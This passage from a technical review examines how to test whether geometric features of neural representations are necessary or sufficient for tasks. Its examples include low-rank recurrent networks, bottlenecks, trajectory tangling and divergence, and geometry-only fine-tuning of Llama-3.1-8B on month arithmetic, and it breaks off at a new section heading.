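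*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models (2026)* uses a design for transformers that could be adapted to recurrent networks. It studies curvature, which is how sharply the path of internal states bends from one position in a text to the next. One version of a 12-layer language model was trained with a penalty on curvature, and another with an equal reward for it. Pushing a feature in both directions helps separate its effect from the effect of having any constraint. The experiment targeted layers 7 and 8. Applying the penalty at other layers consistently raised the prediction error on held-out text, so a feature can look dispensable in one part of a network and useful in another.

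Building a counterexample by hand can sometimes remove the need for a penalty. In *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues (2025) trained 20 networks to remember a direction despite a distracting stimulus during the delay. Most units changed their preferred direction after the cue, which weakened the distractor's effect on the stored memory. In one network, this change reduced the effective strength of the input from 0.02 to 0.001.

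Zahorodnii and colleagues then built networks that protect the memory in other ways. One used recurrent connections much stronger than its input connections, and the other blocked new input once it held a memory. Both performed about as well as the trained networks, so changing the preferred directions isn't necessary. In hand-built networks that combined strong recurrence with changing preferences, performance was high whenever the input's effective strength was less than about a quarter of the recurrent strength, whichever mechanism was responsible. The task seems to require a weak enough distractor signal, and changing the geometry is one way to get it.

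Adding dimensions can also let a network satisfy a penalty on a named feature without changing the part of the code that keeps its memories apart. Suppose a network stores two values along the orthogonal directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and an experimenter penalizes large angles between them. The network can change the directions to (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), which are only about 26 degrees apart. The first two units still hold the two values separately, so the original readouts still recover each value without interference. To prevent this, an experimenter would have to measure the angle within the dimensions that the readout and the recurrent weights use, or limit how many dimensions the network has available.

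## Restricting the number of dimensions a network can use

A geometric penalty makes a feature costly, but a network can keep the feature if losing it would raise the task loss even more. A hard limit on dimension is part of the network's structure, so training cannot trade it away. Researchers have used three kinds:

- A bottleneck is a narrow layer between the recurrent units and the output. The recurrent activity may have many dimensions, but only a few can influence the output.
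- Low-rank connectivity builds the recurrent weights from a small number of vectors. Training can choose the directions that the activity uses, but not how many there are.
- A fixed subspace confines activity to a few directions that the experimenter picks in advance, often at random.

These limits can only remove options, because every rank-2 weight matrix, for example, is also one that an unconstrained network could have learned. If a rank-2 network performs a task, the task needs no more than rank 2. If the rank-2 network does better than an unconstrained one, training the unconstrained network failed to find a solution it could have reached. The limit made a good solution easier to find, but this result doesn't show that the task requires few dimensions.

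### Why low rank means few dimensions

A recurrent weight matrix of rank R can be written as

W = (1/N)(m₁n₁ᵀ + … + m_R n_Rᵀ)

where each m and each n is a vector with one entry per unit. Multiplying W by the firing rates r gives the recurrent input:

W r = m₁(n₁·r)/N + … + m_R(n_R·r)/N

Each n_k·r is a single number that sets how strongly the recurrent input pushes the state along m_k. Recurrence can therefore push the state only along combinations of the R vectors m₁ to m_R, while each external input pushes it along that input's own vector. In any direction perpendicular to all of these, only the leak acts, and less than 1% of the initial activity remains after five time constants. The state x therefore settles into at most R dimensions plus one for each input. A network with rank 2 and two inputs uses at most four dimensions, even if it has 1,000 units. Independent noise in each unit adds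 some scatter in the other directions.

The limit applies to x but not to the firing rates, because tanh is nonlinear. Suppose two units have m = (1, 3). The states 0.2m and 2m lie on one line through the origin, but their firing rates, about (0.20, 0.54) and (0.96, 1.00), do not. The measured dimension of the firing rates may therefore be higher than the rank seems to allow.

Rank limits only the dimension of the flat space that contains the activity. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) call this the embedding dimension in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*. The activity can form a shape of lower dimension inside that space. For example, a rank-2 network can hold its activity on a one-dimensional ring. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the shape's dimension reflects the variables that the activity encodes.

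### One recurrent dimension can be enough

Rank-one networks can learn a task that might seem to need a higher rank. In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) trained networks on a task designed for rats. The animal hears a series of clicks, each from the left or right and high or low in pitch. Depending on the context, it must report either the more common side or the more common pitch. Rank-one networks learned to respond to the relevant property and ignore the other.

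They can do this because the context changes how sensitive individual units are. The slope of tanh, called the gain, is 1 when a unit's input is zero and approaches 0 when the input is large. Near a given state, the coupling from an input I to the decision is the average over units of gain × I × n. Suppose half the units pass on side and the other half pass on pitch, with a coupling of 1 for each. If the context lowers the gain of the pitch units to 0.05, the coupling for pitch falls to 0.05 while that for side stays at 1.

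This solution depends on having two kinds of units. In a large network whose units all come from a single Gaussian distribution centered on zero, the context scales both couplings by the same average gain, so it can weaken side and pitch together but can't select between them. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (2023) explains that the rank sets how many internal variables a network can manipulate, while the number of populations limits what it can compute with them.

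Connectivity resampling tests whether a task needs distinct populations of units. Each unit in a trained low-rank network has one entry in every m, n, input and readout vector, and these entries are the unit's coordinates in a space of connections. Researchers fit a Gaussian distribution to the resulting points and build a new network from units sampled from it. If the new network performs the task, one statistically uniform population is enough. If it fails, they try a mixture of Gaussians, one for each population.

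In such experiments, single-population networks could perform various tasks if their rank was high enough, but they failed at context-dependent decisions and at judging whether two stimuli separated by a delay matched. Networks drawn from two populations could do both. Raising the rank did not enable single-population networks to perform the context task, even when the researchers retrained the fitted distributions. A failure at low rank is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter knows what populations the network has.

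### Rank limits the mechanism

A rank limit can leave performance intact but restrict how the network achieves it. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of ignoring an irrelevant input. Most of the effect of a brief click fades, and the part that lasts depends on how well the click's effect on the firing rates, I, lines up with a direction s called the selection vector. For a given property, the difference in I·s between the contexts where it is relevant and irrelevant is

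Δ(I·s) = ΔI·s̄ + Ī·Δs

where Δ is the change between contexts and a bar is the average over them. The network can change how the input affects the firing rates, which is input modulation, or it can change which part of that effect lasts, which is selection vector modulation.

Rank-one networks can use only input modulation. Let G be a table with each unit's gain on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small change Δr in the firing rates then produces a recurrent effect of

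G W Δr = Gm(n·Δr)/N

The effect depends on Δr only through n·Δr, so n is the selection vector. The context acts through G and cannot change n, because n is a fixed part of the weights. The context can change only the effect of the input itself, which also depends on G.

Additional rank permits an indirect route, in which the input first affects an intermediate variable and that variable then affects the decision. The selection vector becomes

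s = n_d + c n_i

where n_d belongs to the decision and n_i to the intermediate variable. The coupling c between the two variables depends on the gains, so the context can now change s. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-3 network by hand, with one intermediate variable for each input, that relied entirely on selection vector modulation.

Zhang and colleagues also trained 3,892 networks without a rank limit. Networks whose weights had a higher effective dimension used proportionally more selection vector modulation, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Effective dimension here is the sum of the squared singular values of W divided by the largest of them, so it differs from the participation ratio of activity. Selection vector modulation provably requires a rank above one, but networks can solve the task without it. Activity alone may not reveal which mechanism a network uses, because Zhang and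 colleagues also constructed two networks with identical activity but different mechanisms.

### Does a bottleneck make generalization possible?

The claim that low dimension is necessary for generalization is harder to support. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) makes this claim for networks that predict the next step of a 10-dimensional time series. Each series comes from a system with three variables, such as the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Rajpal and Goodman use a random rotation to place these variables in the 10-dimensional space, and add some noise.

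The network has 500 recurrent units with fixed random weights. Their activity passes through a linear bottleneck, trained by gradient descent, to a readout fitted by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. Rajpal and Goodman trained the network on many rotations of three systems, then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three new systems. The network generalized to both with the bottleneck but failed both tests without it, even though it still fitted the training data. They conclude that the bottleneck is necessary.

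The effect of the bottleneck's width points to a different conclusion. The prediction error fell as the layer widened from a few units to 10, the dimension of the input, and rose only slightly beyond that. Ten units do not restrict what this network can compute. If z = W_z r is the activity of the bottleneck and y = W_out z is the output, then

y = (W_out W_z) r

A network without the bottleneck could use the product W_out W_z as its readout and make the same predictions. The bottleneck is therefore not strictly necessary for generalization.

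Bottleneck widths below 10 restrict the network, and they made its predictions worse. With a fixed readout, a bottleneck of width b can produce outputs in only b of the 10 dimensions. A randomly rotated system has on average b/10 of its variance in those dimensions, so at a width of three even the best possible network would miss about 70% of the signal. For any one system, the activity in the wider bottleneck still had only about three important dimensions, possibly because each series has only three underlying variables.

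The comparison shows that training with the additional layer produced a better readout than fitting one directly with ridge regression. Removing the bottleneck also removed the only layer trained by gradient descent, so the layer's narrowness may have had little to do with the result. A fairer comparison would be to train a 500-unit layer in its place, or to train the direct readout by gradient descent. The recurrent units kept their full range of activity in every condition, so the experiment did not test low-dimensional recurrent dynamics. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether networks could generalize without a compressed representation.

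The follow-up, *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), tests whether networks with different recurrent settings develop equally informative bottleneck representations. Its index equals 1 when the information about the three true variables in the bottleneck can't be used to predict the network's recurrent settings. The index rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training. It still rose to about 0.85 when the target series was shuffled in time or replaced with another series, so some of the agreement between networks develops even when they cannot learn the real prediction task. Stretching and shearing don't affect the index, so it doesn't show that the networks' representations share the same angles or distances. Every network in this experiment had a bottleneck, so the experiment doesn't further test whether one is necessary.

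### Extrapolating to new time intervals

Restricting the recurrent weights gives better evidence that low dimensionality can help networks generalize. In *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023) trained networks to produce time intervals by ramping their output up to a threshold at the right moment after a "set" signal. They compared low-rank networks with networks in which training could change every recurrent weight.

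| What indicates the interval | Rank used | Low-rank networks outside the training range | Unconstrained networks outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of a steady cue | 2 | Stronger cues produce longer intervals | The output stops ramping |
| Time between two pulses | 3 | Intervals level off near the longest one in training | Intervals level off in the same way |
| Time between two pulses, plus a steady cue for the range | 3 | New cues shift and extend the range of intervals | New cues have little effect |

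Both kinds of network performed well on the trained intervals and on new ones in between, so low rank was enough for the task. However, the rank-3 networks failed to extrapolate without a steady cue, so extrapolation required more than low rank. In the third task, the networks didn't strictly need the cue to solve training trials. The cue indicated only whether to expect intervals of 800 to 1,550 milliseconds or of 1,600 to 3,100 milliseconds.

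Beiran and colleagues traced the successful extrapolation to combining low rank with a steady cue. In the rank-2 networks, activity moved slowly along part of a ring, and its position on the ring gave the time since the set signal. A stronger cue shifted the ring along a separate input direction and slowed the movement, but barely changed the ring's shape. Cues outside the training range had the same effects, so the output ramped more slowly and the interval became longer. Without a steady cue, the network stored the interval as a position on a short line of nearly stable states. It stored intervals outside the training range at one end of the line, which explains why the output leveled off.

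The unconstrained networks could have learned the same ring, since their possible weights include every rank-2 matrix, but ordinary training did not find a solution that extrapolates. Rank may not be the only reason for this failure, because training the vectors m and n directly also changes the steps that gradient descent takes. Training networks of intermediate rank in the same way would show whether extrapolation gets worse with more dimensions.

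### Navigation at new speeds

In another task, generalization depended on many weak components of the weights. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, networks learned to remember a location on a track and stop there for a reward. On some trials, no cue marked the location, so the networks had to find it by adding up their speed over time. After training, the experimenters split the recurrent weights into components ordered by strength and removed the weaker ones.

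Five components were enough to earn more than 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but earning over 99% required at least 224. At new speeds without a cue, stopping in the right place required more than 128. The two strongest components largely determined the network's estimate of its location, and many weak ones corrected the errors caused by a change in speed. In a two-dimensional maze, 64 components were enough for the maximum reward, but the networks took less efficient routes and their activity encoded location less accurately.

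The navigation networks used high rank to generalize, while the timing networks extrapolated with a rank of two or three. The tasks might explain this difference, since small errors in location add up along the track. But the experimental designs also differ. Beiran and colleagues limited the rank throughout training, so their networks could adapt to the limit, while the navigation networks lost components after learning to use them. Training networks at rank 5 on the navigation task and then testing them at new speeds would show whether the task itself requires high rank.

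### Learning and replay in a fixed subspace

Low dimension could also make learning faster or more stable without being necessary for the task. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, tested this with fixed recurrent weights and a trainable readout. In the constrained networks, the recurrent weights were

W = Q W_k Qᵀ

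where the k columns of Q are random perpendicular directions and W_k is a small k-by-k matrix of random weights. Their default was k = 3, in networks of 100 or 500 units. Tanh can bend activity out of a flat subspace, so they measured the angle between the activity and its initial subspace. It stayed close to zero.

The SPLiT learning rule continuously estimates the main directions of activity and trains a readout from those directions alone. During training, the target signal also feeds back into the recurrent network. With SPLiT, both constrained and unconstrained networks learned to follow a 2 Hz sine wave and to trace handwritten digits. Without the feedback, the unconstrained network could still follow the sine wave but the constrained one could not, so a low-dimensional subspace was not enough on its own.

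The constraint did make learning more efficient under this rule. On the digits, doubling the readout's learning rate reduced the error by a factor of about 2.8 in constrained networks and 1.6 in unconstrained ones, according to the fitted curves. Constrained networks also needed smaller weight changes. When Godin and Thivierge added noise to the target, both kinds of network performed similarly at low noise, but error rose much faster in the unconstrained networks as noise increased. Among constrained networks, those with more dimensions were more sensitive to noise.

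Replay is a harder test because the network no longer receives the target. Godin and Thivierge trained each network on 10 seconds of the sine wave, froze the readout and fed the network's output back as input. Both kinds of network reproduced the wave closely for the first six cycles. By cycles 50 to 55, the unconstrained network was clearly worse than the constrained one, and its error was higher overall. Replay of the digits gave a similar result.

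Part of this difference may come from weaker recurrence in the constrained networks. Godin and Thivierge gave the entries of W_k the same variance, g²/N, as the entries of a full N-by-N matrix. The largest eigenvalue of a random matrix grows roughly with the square root of the matrix's size, so at their default gain of g = 1.5, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1.5 in an unconstrained network of 500 units but only about 0.12 in a constrained one with k = 3. Recurrent activity can become chaotic when g exceeds 1, and chaos would make small replay errors grow. Weaker recurrence could also explain why changing g hardly affected the constrained networks.

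Equalizing the variance of activity within the subspace did not remove the constrained networks' advantage, but this control did not equalize the strength of recurrence. Weak recurrence doesn't explain every result, because unconstrained networks had more trouble learning the digits when g was below 1. For replay, it would be useful to compare constrained and unconstrained networks with the same largest eigenvalue.

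Whether limiting the dimension makes learning easier or harder also depends on the learning rule. FORCE, an older rule that uses the correlations among all the units to update the readout, worked well in unconstrained networks but poorly in constrained ones. On the digits, it did poorly even when the subspace had only one dimension fewer than the full network. Removing one dimension hardly reduces what a network can represent, but it makes the correlation matrix impossible to invert exactly, and FORCE relies on an estimate of that inverse. Godin and Thivierge acknowledge that a modified version of FORCE could avoid the problem. Two of the six other rules they compared also did well in unconstrained networks and poorly in constrained ones.

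## Imposing a geometry and testing whether performance follows

The mildest way to impose a geometric feature is to add a term for it to the task loss, as Sun and colleagues did to make LSTMs develop orthogonal states. If performance improves, this shows only that the feature helps. Stronger methods prescribe the whole path of the network's activity, or drop the task loss and train on the geometry alone. Without the task loss, any improvement must result from training on the geometry, though the geometry itself may not be the cause.

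### Slow activity and faster learning

A network can hold a number in memory by using slow points, which are states where activity barely changes once the input has stopped. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, studied how these states form. In their main task, the network receives a stream of random numbers, a second input marks two of them, and the network must report their sum at the end of the trial. During training, accuracy stayed low for a long time and then jumped. Around the jump, the slow points rearranged within a few passes through the training data.

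The slow points might cause the jump or merely accompany it. To find out, Haputhanthri and colleagues added a penalty on change, called temporal consistency regularization:

L_TC = (1/T) Σ (x_i[t] − x_i[t−1])²

The sum covers all T time steps of a trial and a chosen group of units, here 20 of the network's 40. It penalizes sudden changes more than gradual ones. A unit that moves from 0 to 1 in a single step adds 1 to the sum, while a unit that makes the same change in ten equal steps adds only 10 × 0.1², or 0.1.

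The penalty helped more networks escape the initial plateau, and a stronger penalty shortened the plateau. Large changes in weight decay, a general penalty on big weights, had little effect on the plateau, so the benefit didn't come from just any added constraint. A more specific penalty, which pushes some units toward a plane of stable states, generally worked faster still. Such a plane is already a workable solution to the addition task, and building it into the network before training removed the plateau.

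In a second task, networks had to judge which of two channels had delivered more pulses. They started with very strong recurrent weights, which usually make training difficult. After 30,000 passes through the training data, all 20 networks without the penalty were still on the plateau, while networks with the penalty had left it and learned the task. Networks with ordinary initial weights learned without the penalty, so the task itself doesn't require it. Weight decay also allowed some of the strongly connected networks to learn, but often by shrinking their recurrent weights, which partly removed the difficulty the experiment was meant to study.

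Slow activity can't be sufficient by itself. If the chosen units stay at zero throughout every trial, L_TC is zero but they store no information. The task loss has to make different numbers lead to different slow states.

### Pushing two kinds of evidence apart

A penalty can also impose an angle. Chen, Radkani and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence accumulation from experience and observation in the cingulate cortex*, had two monkeys each choose between two arenas, only one of which could give a reward. One monkey then played for the reward while the other watched. The rewarding arena changed without warning, so an unrewarded trial was evidence for switching, whichever monkey had played. The monkeys gave less weight to outcomes they had only watched.

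Chen and colleagues recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in monitoring outcomes. They found the direction in state space that distinguished unrewarded from rewarded trials, first when a monkey played and then when it watched. The two directions were about 91 degrees apart in one monkey and 76 in the other.

They then trained 200-unit RNNs to add up evidence for switching, with a watched outcome counting half as much as an experienced one. Some networks received every outcome through one shared input, plus a second input indicating who had played. Others received experienced and watched outcomes through separate inputs. Both kinds learned the task with fixed random readouts. The average angle between the two outcome directions was 31 degrees with the shared input and 79 degrees with separate inputs. Near-orthogonal outcome directions are therefore unnecessary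 for this task, even with a fixed readout.

Another variant penalized the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions to push them toward orthogonality. Networks with the shared input then failed the task. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the cingulate cortex receives the two kinds of outcome through independent inputs. If the penalty did make the directions orthogonal, the failure also shows that orthogonality isn't sufficient for the task.

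However, the failure could reflect the difficulty of training. A shared input pushes the network's state in the same direction regardless of who played, so the network has to use the identity input to make the two responses point in different directions. It could do so with two groups of units, one that responds to outcomes only when the monkey plays and another that responds only when it watches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this solution exists but suspect that gradient descent rarely finds it. Applying the same penalty to networks with separate inputs is not a matched control, because they need to change much less to satisfy it. The squared cosine is about 0.74 at 31 degrees and 0.04 at 79 degrees.

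The networks also provide a test of a geometric explanation for why watched outcomes count for less. In the monkeys, the direction that encoded accumulated evidence was closer to the direction for experienced outcomes than to the direction for watched outcomes, so an experienced outcome would move the state farther along the evidence direction. The separate-input networks had the same arrangement, with average angles to the evidence direction of 43 degrees for experienced outcomes and 59 degrees for watched ones. If both outcomes moved the state by the same distance, these angles would give a watched outcome cos 59°/cos 43°, or about 70%, of the weight of an experienced one. The task required 50%, so the sizes of the responses probably differed too. In the shared-input networks, both angles were about 44 degrees, yet watched outcomes still had less weight. A difference in angle can therefore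 contribute to the asymmetry, but the task doesn't require one.

When the readout was allowed to learn, the two outcome directions became more aligned with each other and with the evidence direction than in networks with fixed readouts. Because the fixed-readout networks resembled the recordings more closely, Chen and colleagues infer that the cingulate cortex itself integrates the evidence. That inference depends on the resemblance, since both kinds of readout can support the task.

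### Tracking a ball behind a screen

An imposed representation may change how a network behaves without being needed for good performance. In *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables* (Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri, 2022), humans and monkeys moved a paddle to intercept a ball that disappeared behind a screen for about 0.9 seconds before reaching the paddle. A player could follow the hidden ball moment by moment, or work out its endpoint directly from its starting position and velocity.

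Rajalingham and colleagues trained several hundred small networks to produce the final paddle position. They also trained some of them so that the ball's horizontal and vertical position could be read out linearly from the network's state, either while the ball was visible or throughout the trial. Networks without this second objective could still solve the task, so the task doesn't require an explicit code for the hidden ball's position.

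The added objective made the networks' errors more like those of primates. Rajalingham and colleagues computed the average error for each of 200 starting conditions, then compared the pattern of errors between humans, monkeys and networks. The monkeys' pattern had a noise-corrected correlation of 0.89 with the humans'. Across networks, how accurately a linear decoder could follow the hidden ball explained 36% of the variation in how closely their errors resembled humans', while accuracy on the task explained about 1%.

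Networks that resembled primates more also tended to have slower and smoother activity, which might have caused the resemblance. Rajalingham and colleagues therefore trained another group of networks with penalties that favored slow, smooth activity but no requirement to track the ball. These networks resembled humans more than networks trained on the task alone did, but less than networks trained to track the ball throughout. Smoothness thus seems to explain part of the effect.

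The tracking objective also gave networks information that the others never received: the hidden ball's position at every moment. Networks trained to track position also tended to encode the ball's velocity more clearly, although the loss did not require this. The improved resemblance could therefore come from the position code, the velocity code or the richer training signal. Good performance by these networks is also weak evidence of sufficiency, because the correct paddle position is the ball's final height, and a network that tracked the ball perfectly would already have the answer.

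### Prescribing the activity of every unit

Added penalties leave most of the network's activity free to vary. Target-based training can instead specify what every unit should do at every moment. It relies on the fact that each unit's state is a smoothed copy of its total input. If the recurrent input to every unit follows a chosen time course s(t), the states follow a predictable path. The experimenter therefore needs weights W for which

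W r(t) ≈ s(t)

at every time t. For a single unit, this gives one linear equation per time step, with the unit's incoming weights as the unknowns. Linear regression can solve these equations without sending errors backwards through time. The firing rates r themselves depend on W, so the usual algorithm updates the weights repeatedly while the network runs. Training also has to keep small departures from the path from growing.

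In most applications the experimenter knows the desired output but not the desired internal activity. DePasquale, Cueva and colleagues (2018), in *full-FORCE*, generate targets for the internal activity with a second, random network that receives the desired output as an extra input. The trained network learns to produce internally the signals that the second network gets partly from outside. Giving the second network further inputs as "hints" changes the trained network's dynamics from complex activity to something close to a hand-built solution. To test a particular geometry, an experimenter can skip the second network and specify the targets directly.

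### Tangling and tolerance of noise

Motor cortex sends commands toward the muscles, yet Russo (2018), in *Motor Cortex Embeds Muscle-like Commands in an Untangled Population Response*, found that signals unlike muscle activity dominate its activity. Russo (2019), in *Neural Dynamics and the Geometry of Population Activity*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, explains these signals with a measure called trajectory tangling:

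Q(t) = max over t′ of |v(t) − v(t′)|² / (|x(t) − x(t′)|² + ε)

Here x is the state, v is its rate of change, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Tangling is high if the network passes through two similar states but leaves them in different directions. With constant input, a network can't leave the same state in two different directions.

Russo's test used a network that had to control two imaginary muscles with the signals cos t and sin 2t. Plotted against each other, these signals trace a figure eight. The path passes through the center twice, at t = π/2 with velocity (−1, −2) and at t = 3π/2 with velocity (1, −2). Adding a third internal signal, β sin t, separates the two passes by moving the first to a height of β and the second to −β. The output can stay the same because the readout can ignore the third signal.

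The squared difference between the two velocities is 4, and the squared distance between the states is now 4β². Russo sets ε to a tenth of the state's average squared size. The ratio for this pair of moments is then 40 when β is 0, about 3.6 when β is 0.5, and just under 1 when β is 1.

Russo used target-based training to make 100-unit networks follow this path for different values of β, with 20 random starts for each value. The readout learned to produce the figure eight. Noise tolerance was the largest amount of internal noise at which a network could still be trained to produce the output accurately for five cycles. Networks with low tangling tolerated much more noise than highly tangled networks, which failed with even a little. Paths that encoded recorded muscle activity gave the same result.

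At the crossing, the first component of the velocity has to change by 2 between the heights β and −β, which are 2β apart. If it changes evenly, noise that shifts the state vertically by a small amount η changes the velocity by η/β. The velocity error is therefore ten times the shift when β is 0.1 and equal to it when β is 1. Russo argues more generally that a smooth system has to amplify some small errors when two paths come close and then separate.

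This experiment comes closer to isolating a geometric feature than adding a penalty does, because all the networks had the same target output and training method. But β changes more than the tangling. Raising it from 0 to 1 increases the typical size of the state by 22%, which makes fixed noise smaller relative to the state, and raises the participation ratio from 2 to 3. A sham version could keep β small and add a signal proportional to cos 2t. This would enlarge the path and add a dimension without separating the two passes through the crossing point, because the signal has the same value at both.

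Two of the target path's three signals are also the correct output, so a suitable readout is almost guaranteed. The experiment therefore tests whether low tangling helps a network sustain a known solution under noise, not whether it would lead a network to a solution. Many untangled paths, such as a plain circle, contain no figure eight.

Very low tangling isn't strictly necessary either. Russo trained 1,000 networks in the ordinary way, with varied settings, to reproduce muscle activity recorded from monkeys turning a hand pedal. Nearly all of the 463 that succeeded were less tangled than the muscle activity, but some were still moderately tangled. In *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, networks trained to produce muscle activity at several speeds also developed low tangling, so ordinary training seems to favor it.

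### Knowing when to stop

Low tangling is not enough when a network has to keep count. Suppose it must produce four cycles of a movement and then stop without an outside signal. A circular path has low tangling, but if the network is in the same state at the end of the third and fourth cycles, it can't continue after the third and stop after the fourth.

Russo, Khajeh and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Trajectories in the Supplementary Motor Area and Motor Cortex*, measure this problem with trajectory divergence:

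D(t) = max over t′ and Δ of |x(t + Δ) − x(t′ + Δ)|² / (|x(t) − x(t′)|² + a)

The delay Δ is positive, and a is a small constant. Divergence is high if two states are close together now but far apart later. For example, suppose the state circles at a radius of 1 and drifts a distance h along another axis with each cycle. The states at the ends of the third and fourth cycles are h apart. Soon afterward, one is still circling and the other has come to rest, so they are roughly 1 apart. With a = 0.01, the ratio is about 100 if h is 0 but about 4 if h is 0.5.

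Russo and colleagues first trained networks in the ordinary way to produce either four or seven cycles. When a second input pulse signaled the end, the network's activity followed a repeating loop. When the only input was a starting pulse that indicated the number of cycles, activity in every successful network followed some kind of helix or spiral. They found a similar difference in monkeys. Activity in the primary motor cortex nearly repeated from cycle to cycle, while activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps organize longer actions, followed a rough helix.

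They then imposed the recorded paths on new networks, using four-cycle movements, internal noise and no signal to stop. Networks trained on paths from the primary motor cortex reproduced the cycles but couldn't reliably complete the movement. Some added cycles and others stopped early. Most networks trained on paths from the supplementary motor area followed them from beginning to end.

The successful networks show that the helical path can support counting without an external stop signal. Most but not all of the networks succeeded, so the path did not guarantee success under this training procedure. The two sets of recordings also differ in many ways besides divergence. A more specific test would add a gradual drift of varying size to a path from the primary motor cortex and measure how much drift the network needs to stop on time.

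### Training on geometry alone

The strongest test imposes the geometry without using a task loss. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* with Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer language model rather than a recurrent network. They asked it questions such as which month comes four months after June. The model answered correctly whenever the starting month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but often failed on larger sums. Over 1,074 questions, with sums up to 96, its accuracy was 36.3%.

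Earlier research had found that the model represents numbers as positions on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so June, the sixth month, is at 216 degrees and an offset of 4 is at 144. The angles add up to 360 degrees, which is the position of 10, or October. Circles with other periods help distinguish numbers that share a position on this one. In the model, the points were scattered around their ideal positions.

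Todd and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights to move these points closer to ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The loss acted on the layer 18 representations of the starting month and the offset. One term pulled the average position for each value toward its target, and another controlled how widely points spread around that average. No term compared the model's answer with the correct month.

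| Model | Accuracy on month questions | Average line-break error (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Training on geometry alone | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Original with the improved geometry patched in | 37.3% | 12.9 |

Both versions were trained only on questions with sums up to 24. Their results are effectively equal, since they differ by 1.4 percentage points, or about 15 questions, and each is the best of several configurations.

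The second task was to break lines of text at a fixed width, which the model had to infer from earlier lines. The model represents the number of characters since the last break as a position on a helix. Training on the helix alone removed about half of the error, less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Geometric training still used information about the task. The loss needed the number of the starting month and the size of the offset to place each point, and together these determine the answer. Unlike a randomly initialized RNN, the model had also already learned to turn such representations into month names.

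### Why the patch failed

In the patching control, Todd and colleagues tested the geometry separately from the training that produced it. For each question, they copied the activity on the supervised circles from a trained model into the original model and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose by one percentage point, or about 11 questions. Copying the activity along a same-sized set of random directions had the same negligible effect.

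Training and patching gave such different results because new weights can alter activity in every direction of the model's state space, while the patch changed only the 14 dimensions that the circles occupy. When Todd and colleagues copied activity along the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most, they recovered most of the improvement. The useful changes were therefore in the activity, but mostly outside the geometry that the loss had targeted. One plausible reason is that placing the months and offsets accurately on their circles requires earlier layers to process them better, and the better information then reaches later layers by other routes.

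Training on geometry was thus sufficient to improve this pretrained model, but the sharper circles were not sufficient on the rescue reading, which allows nothing else to change. The patch may have failed because sharp circles combined with otherwise unchanged activity form a state that the later layers do not normally receive, or because the decoder found directions that differ from those the later layers use. Under either explanation, the circles would still not be sufficient in the original model.

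In the line-breaking results, an ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the relevant activity in the original model, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% after geometric training. But the model with ordinary fine-tuning made the smallest errors, so a nearly ideal helix was neither necessary nor sufficient for the best performance in this comparison.

To test whether the particular geometry matters, an experimenter could train the model toward a wrong one, such as the same circles with the numbers assigned to random positions. If accuracy still rose, the benefit would come from making the numbers easier to distinguish, whatever their arrangement.

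### The nearest tests in recurrent networks

Two experiments on RNNs come close to training on geometry alone, but neither fully does so. Russo and colleagues imposed recorded paths on networks and judged the networks by how well they completed those paths, so the measure of success was nearly the same as the training target. Haputhanthri and colleagues gave a random network a brief pulse and trained its activity to settle after the pulse ended. One network acquired 25 stable states, each reached by its own cue. Training activity to stay still can therefore create a memory, but the stable states are again close to what the training imposed.

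An equivalent experiment could start with a network that has partly learned the two-angle memory task. The experimenter would freeze the readout and train only the recurrent weights, with a loss that moves the states toward an ideal Clifford torus, then measure the error in the reported angles. Matching distances alone would not be enough, because a perfect torus could be rotated so that the frozen readout can't decode it. Todd and colleagues avoided this problem by aligning their ideal shapes with the model's existing activity before training. The experimenter would then copy the improved torus into the original network at the start of the delay. The original recurrent weights would update the patched state at every later time step, and may return it to the old geometry before the network responds.

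## Intervening on networks after training

A finished network has fixed weights, so it cannot compensate for a missing feature as it could during training. Removing the feature therefore tests what that network relies on, while a constraint during training tests what the task demands. Running both tests on the same feature can give four combinations of results:

| Feature removed after training | Feature blocked during training | Likely meaning |
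|---|---|---|
| Performance falls | Networks fail to learn | The network relies on the feature, and the task may demand it |
| Performance falls | Networks learn | The network relies on the feature, but the task does not demand it |
| Performance survives | Networks learn | The feature is a by-product, or the network has a backup |
| Performance survives | Networks fail to learn | The feature helps training but not the finished network, or the block did other damage |

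Depending on the edit, a finished network that works without the feature can prove that the task doesn't require it, which is why the last row can look contradictory. Suppose an experimenter deletes one direction from the firing rates r at every time step by multiplying them by a matrix P. The recurrent input becomes W P r and the output becomes J_out P r, exactly as in a network with weights WP and J_out P. The edited network therefore belongs to the same class as the original, and its success is a counterexample to the claim that the task requires the feature. Training may still need the feature as an intermediate step. An edit at a single moment, like the patch of sharpened circles in Todd and colleagues' language model, is not equivalent to any fixed change of weights.

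### Grid cells and the torus

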